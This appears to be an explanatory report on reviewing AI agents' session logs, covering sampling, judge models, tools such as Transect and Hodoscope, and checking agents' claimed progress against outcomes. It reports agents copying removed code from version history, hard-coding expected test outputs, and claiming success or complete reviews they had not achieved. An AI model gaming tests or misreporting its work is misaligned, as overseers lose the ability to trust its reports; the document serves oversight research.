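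An alarm-driven sample consists of the sessions that a monitor flagged. It finds faults that somebody anticipated efficiently, such as an agent deleting a database. But the fault rate among flagged sessions is a poor guide to the rate among unflagged ones, and the sample misses faults that trigger no alarm. It seems sensible to read some sessions of all three kinds and report the results for each kind separately.

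### Storage, privacy and missing logs

In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that a bank with many agents can't afford to keep and process every model call, reasoning step and tool call. They propose more detailed logging where the risk is higher, and point to network security, where tools may record one packet in a thousand. This kind of sampling is a serious problem for reviewing an arc, because a company that keeps a random tenth of its sessions keeps both members of a linked pair only 1% of the time. A better compromise is to keep the short record of every session and save money by sampling only the full transcripts.

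For a small team, the price of storage may matter less than how long the logs are kept. Cloudflare, whose platform can trace agents, includes 20 million events a month in its paid plan and charges $0.60 for each further million. Even at a thousand events per session, the clinic agent's forty sessions would produce only 40,000 events. But the paid plan keeps events for seven days and the free plan for three, so most of the month's events would be deleted before a monthly review. The team would need to export the traces to its own storage.

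Those traces may also contain patient data. The company forbids its agent to copy patient records into its notes, but if the agent queries the booking database, a full transcript includes whatever the query returned. What gets stored by default differs even between the frameworks that Cloudflare documents. Think stores no message or tool contents unless the developer asks for them, while Flue stores them unless the developer opts out. A company that never checks the default could end up with patient data it did not want or with traces that lack the contents a reviewer would read. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend deciding what to log, who may see it and how long to keep it while the log format is being designed.

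An append-only log makes later deletion awkward. Kainan and Hershman's design stores transcripts separately and puts a digest of each one (a short fingerprint computed from the file) into a signed statement with the main facts about the work. If the company has to delete a transcript for privacy reasons, the statement remains. They also note that starting in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. This requirement doesn't automatically extend to a tool used to develop another product, so the clinic company may have to choose its own retention period.

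Some sessions leave no log. Kainan and Hershman's rule is that "absence is not a pass". A valid signature shows that nobody has altered a statement since the signer produced it, but not that the statement is complete or true. The reviewer can look for gaps by comparing the number of session records with closed tickets, code changes and the model provider's bill. The reviewer counts missing sessions as unknown. There's little reason to assume they resemble the others, since a crash can end both a session and its logging.

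The agent should also be unable to edit the log. Kainan and Hershman keep the log store and the signing key where the agent's tools can't access them, and Lin and colleagues gave their editing agent read-only access to the records of past runs.

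## Reading hundreds of sessions

The clinic agent runs forty sessions a month, or 480 a year. Nobody at the company will read all of those transcripts, and the short record of each session contains only the information that someone thought to include a field for. Reviewers therefore have a language model read the transcripts first, summarize them and flag passages for a person to read. The model's output contains many small claims about what the agent did, and some are wrong, so the reviewer has to check them against the transcripts before acting on them.

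### From transcripts to a finding

The review starts with reading some transcripts by hand. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, warn that people tend to rush or skip this step. They suggest reading transcripts of different lengths, reading only the start and end of some to cover more of them, and including successful runs that finished suspiciously fast. In their worked example, models did unexpectedly badly on a set of cybersecurity challenges, and reading low-scoring transcripts showed that some models had refused to continue. A keyword search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few of these refusals but missed others that were phrased differently, so someone who began with the search would have undercounted them without knowing it.

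The reviewer also needs to check that the logs contain enough information to answer the question. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), missing instructions, actions or outcomes are the most common obstacle.

Next, software splits each transcript into units that the reviewer can compare. A unit can be one tool call with its result, or a phase, meaning consecutive steps with one purpose. Single calls are better for finding a particular act, such as closing a ticket without a fix, while phases better show how the agent spent a session.

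A language model then summarises each unit. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) prompts the model for about ten words on what the agent did and ten on why, without the names of files or libraries, so similar actions in different codebases get nearly identical summaries. The clinic reviewer would have to change this instruction, because "Failed to reproduce a reported bug" would match every failed attempt of the year and leave out the word "bookings", which connects the three tickets.

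A judge can then group the summaries, or the units themselves, by assigning labels from a fixed list, or software can cluster summaries with similar meanings. Clio, a tool that Anthropic described in 2024, clusters summaries of conversations with Claude so that analysts can see how people use the model without reading individual chats. Docent, from the research group Transluce, turns a reviewer's question into a precise rubric and looks for matching behaviour across transcripts. Inspect Scout, from Meridian Labs, runs scanners over a collection of transcripts. Each scanner is either a fixed rule or a prompt to a judge.

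The reviewer puts the groups on a timeline with other recorded events, such as a change of model or a message from an engineer. The clinic company could add the weekly count of lost appointments. Finally, the reviewer returns to the passage behind each interesting label and reads some of the surrounding turns, which Dubois and colleagues suggest should be about five on either side.

### Transect and a run of 13 million tokens

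*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source package that does much of this work. The UK government's AI Security Institute released the paper in October. The reviewer first writes a "Spec", a configuration that describes the task and defines the activities to look for, and can reuse it for every run of that kind of task.

Transect numbers the model's outputs in order and uses those numbers as its timeline, so the timeline shows order but not elapsed time. Structural scanners copy facts from the log, such as token use, operators' messages and the points where the software compressed the agent's context. Judged scanners use a language model to label what the agent was doing. The report shows results from both kinds of scanner on the same axis and links each label to the turns it came from.

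Pilditch and colleagues demonstrate Transect on a test of AI research. The agent received a brief based on a finished but unpublished paper by human researchers, and had to produce its own paper on the same problem. The problem was to detect, without access to the correct answers, when changes in incoming data would make a certain kind of model less accurate. The main agent, or orchestrator, ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and launched sub-agents 79 times. Together they generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from the sub-agents.

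A judge labelled each of the orchestrator's 580 outputs by its main activity. Only two outputs got the label "Hypothesising", which covers proposing a new mechanism, approach or explanation, while 56 got "Reflecting" and 27 got "Evidence interpretation". In both "Hypothesising" outputs, the orchestrator was planning theoretical results for a detector it had already proposed, and it handed the work to a sub-agent.

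The token counts give a similar picture. Transect counts "new-work" tokens, which include new text the models read as well as text they wrote, so the total here is 14.5 million:

| Activity | New-work tokens |
|---|---|
| Reviewing its own manuscript | 7.8 million |
| Writing the manuscript | 2.9 million |
| Operational work, such as permissions and file management | about 2.2 million |
| Developing ideas for a solution | about 22,000 |

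The run began with a long stretch of operational work, during which a human operator often had to help the agent access its tools. Some evidence for the emphasis on the manuscript doesn't depend on a judge. A structural scanner recorded 922 cases of one session opening a file that another had written, and 614 of them involved the manuscript folder.

The small number of "Hypothesising" labels is harder to interpret because each output got only one label. An output that mostly fixed code but also proposed an idea would count as debugging. But even if the judge had missed nine out of ten hypothesising outputs, the true number would be about twenty out of 580, so it's fairly safe to say the orchestrator rarely spent a whole output on forming hypotheses.

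We can't say the same of the whole system. The activity labels cover only the orchestrator, and Transect assigns a sub-agent's tokens to whatever the orchestrator was doing when it launched that sub-agent. If a sub-agent had a new idea while reviewing the manuscript, its tokens would count as review. Tokens are also a poor measure of thought, because a good idea can take far fewer of them than a careful review of a long paper.

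The case also doesn't show what caused the pattern. Pilditch and colleagues suggest that the agent may prefer manageable operational and writing tasks, that the software around it may support scientific work poorly, or that some of its reasoning may not appear in the transcript. Telling these explanations apart would require repeating the run with a changed set-up, such as one that makes the agent compare several ideas before writing anything. The researchers call their analysis descriptive. It covers one attempt at one task, and they had no expert labels to check the judge against. They also didn't test whether Transect saves reviewers time or helps them miss less.

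Their comparison of references is better supported because it uses outside registries. They could not confirm 18 of the 46 references in the agent's paper, compared with 4 of the 69 in the human paper. A missing match doesn't prove that the agent invented a reference, but the unconfirmed references give the reviewer a short list to check.

### Searching without a list of faults

Transect's judges look for activities that someone has defined, although its built-in scanners include a "none of the above" option. Hodoscope, which Zhong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University introduced in April 2026, needs no list of faults. It looks for behaviors that are much more common in one group of runs than in others, and a person decides whether they matter.

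Hodoscope treats every tool call as a separate action. After summarising the actions, it converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and places it on a two-dimensional map where similar actions tend to lie close together. The reviewer chooses the groups to compare, such as different models on the same test. For K groups, Hodoscope calculates the following at each point p on the map:

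Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [1/(K − 1)] Σ f_h(p), summed over every other group h.

Here f_g(p) is the density of group g's actions around p. A high Δ_g(p) means group g does something unusually often, and the reviewer reads a few of its actions near p.

This led Zhong and colleagues to a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which an agent must rewrite a software library after most of its code is removed. The removed code was still in the version history, so agents could copy it. On the map, MiniMax-M2.5 had a distinctive cluster of commands that searched this history. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history and tested the models again, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and it took almost four times as long. Four other models each lost about 12.5 points.

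All these scores are close to multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests a test of sixteen tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 lost five tasks and the other models lost two each. Ordinary variation between runs could explain part of a two-task loss, so the evidence of inflated scores is strongest for MiniMax-M2.5.

Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before finding a clear example of the fault. Besides Commit0, they used two tests with known problems: SWE-bench, where some agents had copied fixes from the version history, and ImpossibleBench, whose tasks agents can pass only by cheating.

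| Test | Share of actions showing the fault | Average position of first example, random order | Average position, Hodoscope's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 6 | 1 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 29 | 3 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 91 | 4 |

Hodoscope helps most with rare faults, which take a long time to find by random reading. But these figures measure a computed reading order, and fixed rules decided what counted as an example. The tool's developers inspected the maps in the case studies, and other reviewers might take longer to recognise a fault.

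Hodoscope also loses much of its advantage if all the groups it compares share a fault. If the clinic agent neglects bookings equally in every month, comparing January with June won't reveal the neglect. It might be better to compare the agent's sessions with ones in which human engineers, or another agent, maintained similar software, because the map could then show work that the others did and the clinic agent didn't. Rare faults can also be hard to find, since a fault that occurs in only one or two runs may not form a visible cluster.

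### Open search and fixed rubrics

A judge given only a general instruction to look for suspicious behaviour cannot replace open search. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent had looked up the correct fix in the version history, and the judge labelled it "a routine investigation step". The judge identified the problem only after they described the known exploit.

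This was a single example with one judge, so it shows that a blind spot exists but not how common such blind spots are. Engineers often have good reason to search the version history, but the test didn't include an innocent search, so we don't know whether the better-informed judge could distinguish one from an improper search.

Adding examples to a rubric can make a judge worse. Zhong and colleagues gave four judges a prompt for detecting cheating on ImpossibleBench, with and without six examples found using Hodoscope. They measured AUC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen cheating run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. The examples raised AUC from 0.619 to 0.684 for GPT-4o-mini, but lowered it from 0.967 to 0.926 for GPT-5.4-mini. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, GPT-5.4-mini caught 86% of cheating runs without the examples and 58%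 with them. The examples may have drawn its attention away from other forms of cheating. It seems wise to test any change to a rubric on sessions whose correct labels are known.

Fixed rubrics are still necessary for counting. If the reviewer changes the definition of "abandoned investigation" between March and April, a rise in the count may come entirely from the new definition. Open search can find an abandoned investigation that nobody expected, but a cluster on a map is not an estimate of how often investigations are abandoned.

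The clinic company could use both by searching openly through a random half of the year's sessions, writing definitions for what it finds, and applying those definitions unchanged to the other half. Pilditch and colleagues likewise recommend assessing a set of labels on different transcripts from those used to develop it. Dubois and colleagues suggest including an "other" category and asking the judge to explain each use of it. When that category grows, it's time for another open search.

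### Selecting traces and working back to a cause

Once a reviewer has found a group of failures, they still need to decide which ones to examine and find where each one began. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes STRACE, a system developed at Microsoft Research that automates both steps. STRACE is meant to improve an agent's instructions, but its method is also useful for review.

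STRACE first has a language model read the agent's source code and map how its components depend on each other. It then writes a small program that extracts each run's outcome and any component errors from the logs. For each component, it calculates a severity, which is the probability that a run fails when that component reports an error. If a component reported errors in 30 runs and 27 of those failed, its severity would be 0.9. STRACE also looks for repeated patterns, such as an agent calling the same tool again and again without progress. It groups similar failures and keeps a few examples from each group.

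For each example, STRACE starts where the failure became visible and follows the dependencies backwards. It discards steps that could not have influenced the failure, and a language model searches the rest for the first mistake. In one run, a repair component repeated itself until time ran out. STRACE traced the loop to an earlier component that had sent the task down an unsuitable repair path. In 12 of 25 selected failures, STRACE traced the failure to an earlier component than the one where it appeared.

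Chang and colleagues then used these diagnoses to write general rules into the instructions of the components at fault. On VeruSAGE-Bench, a test in which agents prove that programs are correct, the success rate rose from 42.5% to 58.5%, which was 11.3 points above the best competing method. The gain is good evidence that the whole procedure produces useful instructions. It doesn't show how many of the 12 reassigned causes were right, because a sensible rule can help even if the diagnosis behind it was wrong.

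STRACE also needs access to the agent's code or the software around it. It would probably have missed the clinic agent's three closures, because it concentrates on failed runs and the ticket system recorded those sessions as closed tickets with no errors. For STRACE to catch them, the company would first have to count "closed without a fix" as a failure.

Selecting sessions can help even when a model has room to read all of them. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) reports a small synthetic test with one model family and first-draft prompts. Of the 26 harmful cases in each of two test sets, the model caught 25 and 19 when it read a selected subset of 50 items, and 23 and 13 when it read every session at once. The clinic reviewer might therefore give a judge all the sessions about bookings together before trying all 480. But the judge can't find anything in sessions it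 isn't given, so the reviewer should also try other groupings.

### Right about the fact, wrong about the cause

A judge can correctly report what went wrong in a session and still be wrong about why. The most direct figures come from mabl, a company whose agents write software tests, in an account of its own system. One of its agents reads transcripts of other agents' sessions without access to the source code. According to mabl, the errors this agent reports are real almost 100% of the time, but its explanations of them are right only about 75–80% of the time. Mabl says it monitored thousands of sessions but doesn't explain how it scored the explanations, and its figures may not apply to other judges.

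mabl's example shows how a wrong explanation leads to a useless fix. The reviewing agent reported that another agent kept trying to delete a step in a test and that the server kept failing to delete it. That would suggest making the system retry the deletion. A second agent, which could read the code, found that the deletion had worked. The step was gone by message 463, but another mechanism had created it again by message 467.

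The company also found the reviewing agent's overall quality scores misleading. The company's most expensive defect scored 95 out of 100 because the agent under review had handled the failure gracefully. The clinic agent's well-explained "cannot reproduce" closures might score highly for the same reason.

Research on failure attribution, the task of finding where a failed run went wrong, makes a related distinction between step accuracy and agent accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error ultimately made the system fail. Step accuracy is the share of cases in which a judge finds that step, while agent accuracy is the share in which it names the right agent. Since an agent may act many times in a run, a judge can name the right agent but the wrong step. A reviewer told that a judge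 is "80% accurate" should ask which of these the figure measures.

How a judge receives the log may also matter. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) compares showing the judge the whole log, going through it step by step, and repeatedly asking which half contains the error. Halving narrows 500 steps to one in about nine questions, but an early wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half.

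A judge's reasons for blaming a step need to be checked separately from its choice of step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a language model to score another model's stated reasons on whether they agree with human judgments, fit the context, explain the failure adequately and lead to reasonable suggestions. Replacing the scorer with either of two other models left the ranking of the tested models almost unchanged, although all three scorers could share the same mistakes.

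It therefore makes sense for an arc review to record facts and causes in separate fields. In the clinic example, the transcript shows that the agent made test bookings and that all six stayed in place. "Probably user error" is only a hypothesis. An engineer could test another hypothesis in a few minutes by changing the phone number on a test booking and checking whether the booking disappears.

### Limiting the analyst's freedom

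Two careful reviewers can get different results from the same sessions because they may choose different judges, definitions, units or statistics, and each choice may be easy to defend. If a reviewer tries several combinations and reports only the most interesting result, readers can't tell how much that result depends on those choices.

The simplest protection is to fix the configuration in advance. The reviewer writes down which sessions to include, the definitions, the exact judge model, the number of readings and the planned comparisons, and dates any later change. Software defaults count as choices too. If a user doesn't specify which attempts at a task to analyse, Transect picks the earliest successful one when there is one. A reviewer looking for failures could miss them by keeping that default.

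Labelling the same outputs more than once shows how stable the labels are. In the Transect case, the same judge read all 580 outputs five times and gave 474 of them the same activity label each time. Pilditch and colleagues point out that this measures consistency and not correctness. The judge and the agent were both Claude Opus 4.7, so they may have shared some blind spots. Using different models as judges would help, but measuring how often the labels are right requires human labels or another outside reference.

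Raw agreement can look good when most sessions are routine. Suppose two judges each mark three of the forty clinic sessions as involving lost bookings, but have only one session in common. They agree on 36 of the forty, or 90%, while disagreeing about most of the sessions that matter. Krippendorff's α corrects for agreement by chance:

α = 1 − D_o/D_e

D_o is the observed rate of disagreement, here 0.10, and D_e is the rate expected by chance, here about 0.14. α is about 0.29, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. When Transect compares several judge models, it shows a red warning for any α below 0.66.

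Transect also warns about a single judge that agrees with itself more than 95% of the time. The task may be easy, or the judge may be reacting to the category names and ignoring their definitions. To check, the reviewer can replace the names with neutral codes, keep the definitions and rerun the analysis. If the software reuses the judge's saved answers, the repeated analysis will look perfectly stable even though the judge hasn't read anything again.

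Even a fairly accurate judge can badly overstate how common a rare fault is. Suppose 12 of the year's 480 sessions contain some fault. The judge catches 11 of them, but also wrongly flags about 5% of the other 468, or 23 sessions. It flags 34 sessions in total, and only a third of them contain the fault. If human checks have established the judge's catch rate s and false-alarm rate f, the reviewer can estimate the true share p from the flagged share q:

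p = (q − f)/(s − f)

With these numbers, p is 2.5%, or twelve sessions, which is the correct count. The estimate becomes unreliable if f is uncertain and close to q, as it often will be for rare faults.

To measure those error rates, a person has to reread some sessions blind, with the transcript and the definitions but without the judge's label or the conclusion the reviewer hopes to support. Transect has an optional second check by a language model, but that model is given the first label, so the check isn't blind. The blind sample should also mix flagged and unflagged sessions, because rereading only flagged ones reveals false alarms but not missed faults. In this example, the judge left 446 sessions unflagged. If a person reads 59 of them at random and finds no fault, the judge has probably missed it in fewer than 5% of the unflagged sessions. That could still be about twenty missed sessions,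 more than the judge correctly found.

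## Checking claimed progress against measured outcomes

An accurate account of what the clinic agent did in each session doesn't show whether the work helped anyone. If the agent writes that bookings are more reliable than a month ago, the reviewer needs evidence that could prove the claim wrong.

The agent's own report is weak evidence of progress. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files.

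Someone or something else therefore has to evaluate the claim, and it matters where that evaluator gets its evidence. An in-band evaluator sees only what the agent produced, such as its transcript, notes and code. An out-of-band evaluator reads outcomes from a source the agent does not write to, such as a weekly count of patients who arrived to find they had no slot.

### A signup page with simulated visitors

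Park and Choi tested how much this difference matters. Their agent edited a small web application to increase signups. It could change the landing page, the signup steps and the marketing text. Many different edits might work, so no simple test could check the answer.

A simulator generated the signups. In each cycle, it calculated the probability of signing up from four properties of the application: whether the page had a clear signup button, how large the page was, how many steps the process had, and how long the text was. It then applied that probability to a fixed group of simulated visitors. Every cycle within a run used the same random numbers, so any change in signups came from the edits rather than luck.

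The agent did not know the formula and could not reach the simulator, which ran on a separate network. Before each run, the researchers confirmed that the agent could not fetch a secret string from that network. They also scanned its output for the string in every cycle and never found it. The agent could therefore change the count only by changing the application.

In each cycle the agent proposed a change and an evaluator decided whether to keep it. The software put a kept change live and undid a rejected one, and the agent received the verdict before its next attempt. A separate monitor recorded what each change did to signups, whatever the evaluator decided. Park and Choi compared three evaluators:

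- The self-report gate kept any change that the agent made and described as an improvement.
- The judge was a stronger model than the agent. It read the full files, the differences from the live version and its own earlier verdicts, but not the signups. Its prompt told it to reject by default and warned that decorative additions can make a page heavier and lower signups.
- The out-of-band gate kept a change only if simulated signups rose.

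Each evaluator controlled three runs of six cycles, which makes 54 cycles in total.

### What the evaluators kept

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but signups did not rise in 56% of them. Because the agent claimed improvement every time, its claims can't be used to tell which changes worked.

| Evaluator | Changes kept, out of 18 | Mirage rate | Useful changes rejected | Mean signups at the peak | Mean signups at the end |
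|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report gate | 18 | 0.56 | none | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Judge | 9 | 0.44 | 37.5% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Out-of-band gate | 8 | 0 (by definition) | none | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The mirage rate is the share of kept changes that left signups the same or lower. The runs started from a mean of 33.3 signups and ended well above that with all three evaluators.

The gate in the last row keeps only changes that raise the count, so the zero in that row and a final count equal to the peak were guaranteed. The experiment's real findings are about the two in-band evaluators.

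The judge was clearly better than the self-report gate, since it kept only 40% of the unhelpful changes. But four of the nine changes it kept lowered signups, and it rejected three of the eight useful ones. It approved a new styled header with a list of benefits, and signups fell by 23. It also approved a short piece of social proof (evidence that other people use the service) above the signup button, and signups fell by 10. It rejected two rewrites for possibly breaking links, though they would have raised signups by 15 and 16.

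A stricter judge would probably have kept fewer harmful changes but rejected more useful ones. Park and Choi argue that even a more careful judge could have worked out only the size of the page from the files, not how much size mattered to these visitors.

### One run, cycle by cycle

The first run under the self-report gate went like this:

| Cycle | Change | Signups afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 33 |
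| 1 | Removed two early steps from the signup process | 47 (+14) |
| 2 | Rewrote the landing page with a headline about benefits and a clear button | 95 (+48) |
| 3 | Removed a verification step | 104 (+9) |
| 4 | Added social proof above the button | 98 (−6) |
| 5 | Added an email field to the landing page | 97 (−1) |
| 6 | Added a testimonial from a named customer | 91 (−6) |

The agent's record of this run lists six improvements, all of them common advice for signup pages. A reviewer reading only that record could not find the turning point after cycle 3. A reviewer comparing only the start with the end would also miss it, because a rise from 33 to 91 signups looks like steady success. To see the loss of 13 signups, the reviewer needs a count after every change.

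Park and Choi suggest that the early gains came from fixing large, obvious faults, where a sensible-looking edit usually works. Once the agent has fixed those, a sensible-looking edit is less likely to work. If this is right, the agent's own verdicts become less reliable as an arc goes on, though runs of six cycles can't establish that.

### Whether the missing information explains the gap

The experiment hid the one thing that decided success, so the judge was arguably bound to lose. Park and Choi therefore ran a control in which they gave every evaluator the full list of requirements. The task was to meet all five: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and 40 to 80 words of text.

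The judge's mirage rate fell from 0.44 to 0.00, so the same model could evaluate edits well when it was told what counted as success. The self-report gate still had a rate of 0.50, because it never compared the agent's claims with the list. In an earlier version of the control, the software cut off part of the judge's input, and the judge's rate was 0.17. A judge given shortened transcripts may therefore make errors on a task it could otherwise handle.

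Another possible explanation was that the out-of-band gate helped the agent think of better edits by reporting how many signups each change had gained or lost. In three further runs, the gate returned only its verdict. Final signups averaged 110.0 (range 104 to 122), compared with 113.0 (range 92 to 130) when the gate also reported the numbers. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from deciding correctly which edits to keep, although three runs per version are too few to rule out some help from the numbers.

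### How far the result reaches

Park and Choi are independent researchers and describe their work as a pilot. It used one agent model, one judge model and one open-ended task, with three runs per evaluator. Some runs with different evaluators also ended closer together than the averages suggest. The weakest out-of-band run ended at 92 signups, and the self-report run in the table above ended at 91.

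The simulated world is a more serious limit. Four properties determine everything that happens in it, and the researchers chose their weights. If social proof had attracted visitors, the judge would have looked better. Park and Choi cite research on online experiments in which, by some reports, about two-thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible failed to improve the measured outcome. This makes it believable that sensible-looking edits often fail, but it doesn't show how often a judge would mistake such edits for improvements in other settings. The 0.44 is specific to this set-up and shouldn't be used as an estimate for other agents.

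Park and Choi also changed the definition of a mirage. Their draft plan counted only kept changes that left signups exactly the same. Under that definition, all three rates are zero, because every unhelpful change that the in-band evaluators kept lowered signups. The amended definition also counts changes that lowered signups, which makes more sense because a fall is worse than no change. They disclose the amendment and report both versions, but they had not formally frozen their plan before the pilot, so the results are best treated as exploratory.

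The idea for the experiment came from the six-week deployment mentioned earlier, a consumer web service whose agent loop ran for 61 cycles. The loop accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visitor arrivals, signups, payments and search listings stayed flat or at zero. The agent noticed the stagnation, but the loop rewarded analysis, so noticing it could count as progress.

The agent turned from analysis to shipping changes after the service began rewarding outcomes and added an out-of-band evaluator to enforce this. But the service introduced the rule and the evaluator together, and there was no second deployment for comparison. Park and Choi also report only that the agent's behaviour changed, not that signups rose. Given these limits, the case can only serve as motivation for the experiment, which is how they present it.

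### An outcome can also be the wrong target

In one of the judge's runs, the agent removed the step in which new users confirm their email address. Simulated signups rose by seven. The judge had rejected the change because it would inflate the number of unverified signups, and the rejection counted as a mistake in the experiment.

A real company might well agree with the judge, since the extra signups could include mistyped addresses and people who never return. Cycle 3 in the table above also removed a verification step, so some of that run's apparent progress is doubtful. An out-of-band gate protects against an agent's persuasive account of its work, but it approves any change that raises the chosen number.

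It helps to measure a second outcome that would get worse if the first improved for a bad reason. For the signup page, this could be the number of new users still active a month later. At the clinics, lost appointments would fall if the software stopped patients from changing their phone numbers, and a count of failed phone-number changes would reveal that.

### When an in-band judge is enough

Reading an agent's work is sometimes enough to detect cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems in a setting where they could easily cheat, for example by copying the expected answers from a test file into their programs. A judge then read each problem and the submitted code. On clearly specified problems, GPT-5 as the judge raised one false alarm and, as far as the researchers know, missed no cheating.

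There were only 12 confirmed cases of cheating, and people mainly reviewed solutions that an automated check had flagged, so cases that every check missed could remain undetected. Gabor and colleagues also expect cheating to be harder to recognise in larger codebases with more complex aims. But their result fits Park and Choi's control. If a program contains a list of answers to known test inputs, the judge can find the evidence of cheating in the code alone.

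However, evidence in the record doesn't help if the judge fails to use it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied false success, in which an agent claims to have finished a task but the state of the system shows otherwise. For example, an agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund. In simulated airline and retail service, 45–48% of failed runs were false successes.

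Advani asked five judge models, with five prompts each, to tell false successes from real ones. The best AUC was 0.64, not far above the 0.5 that guessing would achieve. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't raise the best result.

In the basic version of the test, the judges read the whole run, including tool calls and their results, but gave too much weight to the agent's tone. They rated failed runs that ended confidently as more successful than failed runs in which the agent admitted the problem.

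Advani trained a simple word-frequency classifier on labelled runs, and it did better than the judges. When each method could send 10% of runs to a person for review, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it lost much of its accuracy when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones. It also needed labels based partly on recorded outcomes, so it doesn't remove the need for out-of-band evidence.

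These figures have limits. Advani identified false successes partly from the wording of the final message, although a manual check confirmed 91.5% of the labels sampled. Newer judges may do better than the five tested. In a telecom setting where the simulated customer could check the result, false successes made up only 3% of failures, but that was one setting with 15 cases.

An in-band judge is therefore enough if the work itself contains the evidence of success and the judge has used such evidence correctly on cases with known outcomes. The clinic company could let a judge confirm that an exported file has the right columns, but the company has to look at the appointments themselves to find out whether patients keep them.

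### Visible and held-out tests

Many software teams would use automated tests as their outside evidence. But if the agent can see the tests and revise its code until they pass, a pass is weaker evidence about the rest of the software. A held-out test is one kept out of the improvement loop while changes are being chosen.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' scores on visible and held-out tests across 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run the visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. The held-out tests combined the same features, as a real user would, without adding requirements. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. In the worst runs (the 90th percentile), the gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold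 increase in program size. The fit was loose (R² = 0.21), so program size is a poor guide to the gap in any one project.

In the most extreme case, the task was to write a C compiler. At one point the search had a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. An agent also produced a 2,900-line table of the expected outputs for the visible test programs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search selected the table because it compared only visible scores.

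Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but failed together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out scores "reward hacking". That label seems too broad, since an agent may be unable to build the harder system. When they added visible tests of combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler. Whatever the cause, the visible score overstated how much of the system worked.

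Held-out tests can miss the same faults as visible ones. Gabor and colleagues held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and found three shortcut solutions that passed every test, including the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues also examined a separate C compiler that Claude had written under human supervision. The compiler had passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs but passed only 83.3% of their held-out tests, mostly because it accepted invalid programs that it should have rejected. The standard suite didn't check for this, so holding back a random part of it would not have revealed the fault.

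In an earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues reprint as an appendix, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. In 73.8% of cases, a program ran faster by itself but did not speed up the full training job. The researchers also had the agent review its own changes and scores for signs that it was exploiting the test. Two versions of this review reduced the problem from 78.5% of cases to about 60%. But one of them, which prompted a review after every big improvement, raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a different set of tasks. This is close to arc-level review, except that the agent reviewed itself and received no new evidence about outcomes. The mixed result suggests that such reviews are unreliable without that evidence.

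### How held-out tests wear out

A held-out test becomes less independent every time the loop uses its result to choose a change. Suppose the clinic agent tries twenty changes that have no real effect, and the company keeps any change whose improvement is statistically significant at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one useless change passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

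The company would then see one significant improvement and could forget the nineteen failures. The company can bring the overall risk of a false positive back to about 5% by testing each change at the 0.25% significance level.

This correction is not enough if the agent learns from the test results. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, point out that standard corrections assume nobody used the test data to design the candidate changes. If the agent sees which test bookings failed, it can write a change that helps only those bookings.

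*cua-speedrun* (2026) describes a coding agent that looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent tried 34 candidate methods and could see its average prediction error on six models, which fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. One extra model is a small check, but an error of 0.01 points should have aroused suspicion even without it.

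Sun and colleagues propose telling the loop only whether it may keep a change, without scores or failed cases. Their method also demands stronger evidence as the search goes on. If α is the acceptable risk of keeping any useless change over the whole search, each comparison in round t gets only

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)],

where p is the number of changes kept so far and K is the number of candidates per round. C(t − 1, p) counts the ways in which those p acceptances could have fallen among the earlier rounds. The method has to allow for every possible history because each one could have led the agent to different candidates.

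The evidence needed to accept a new version grows quickly over the rounds. The method compares two versions on the tasks where exactly one of them succeeds. With α = 0.05, one candidate per round, and δ split evenly between the decision and estimating the size of the gain, a new version that loses none of these tasks has to win at least eight in round 1 and at least 29 in round 20, if three versions have been accepted by then.

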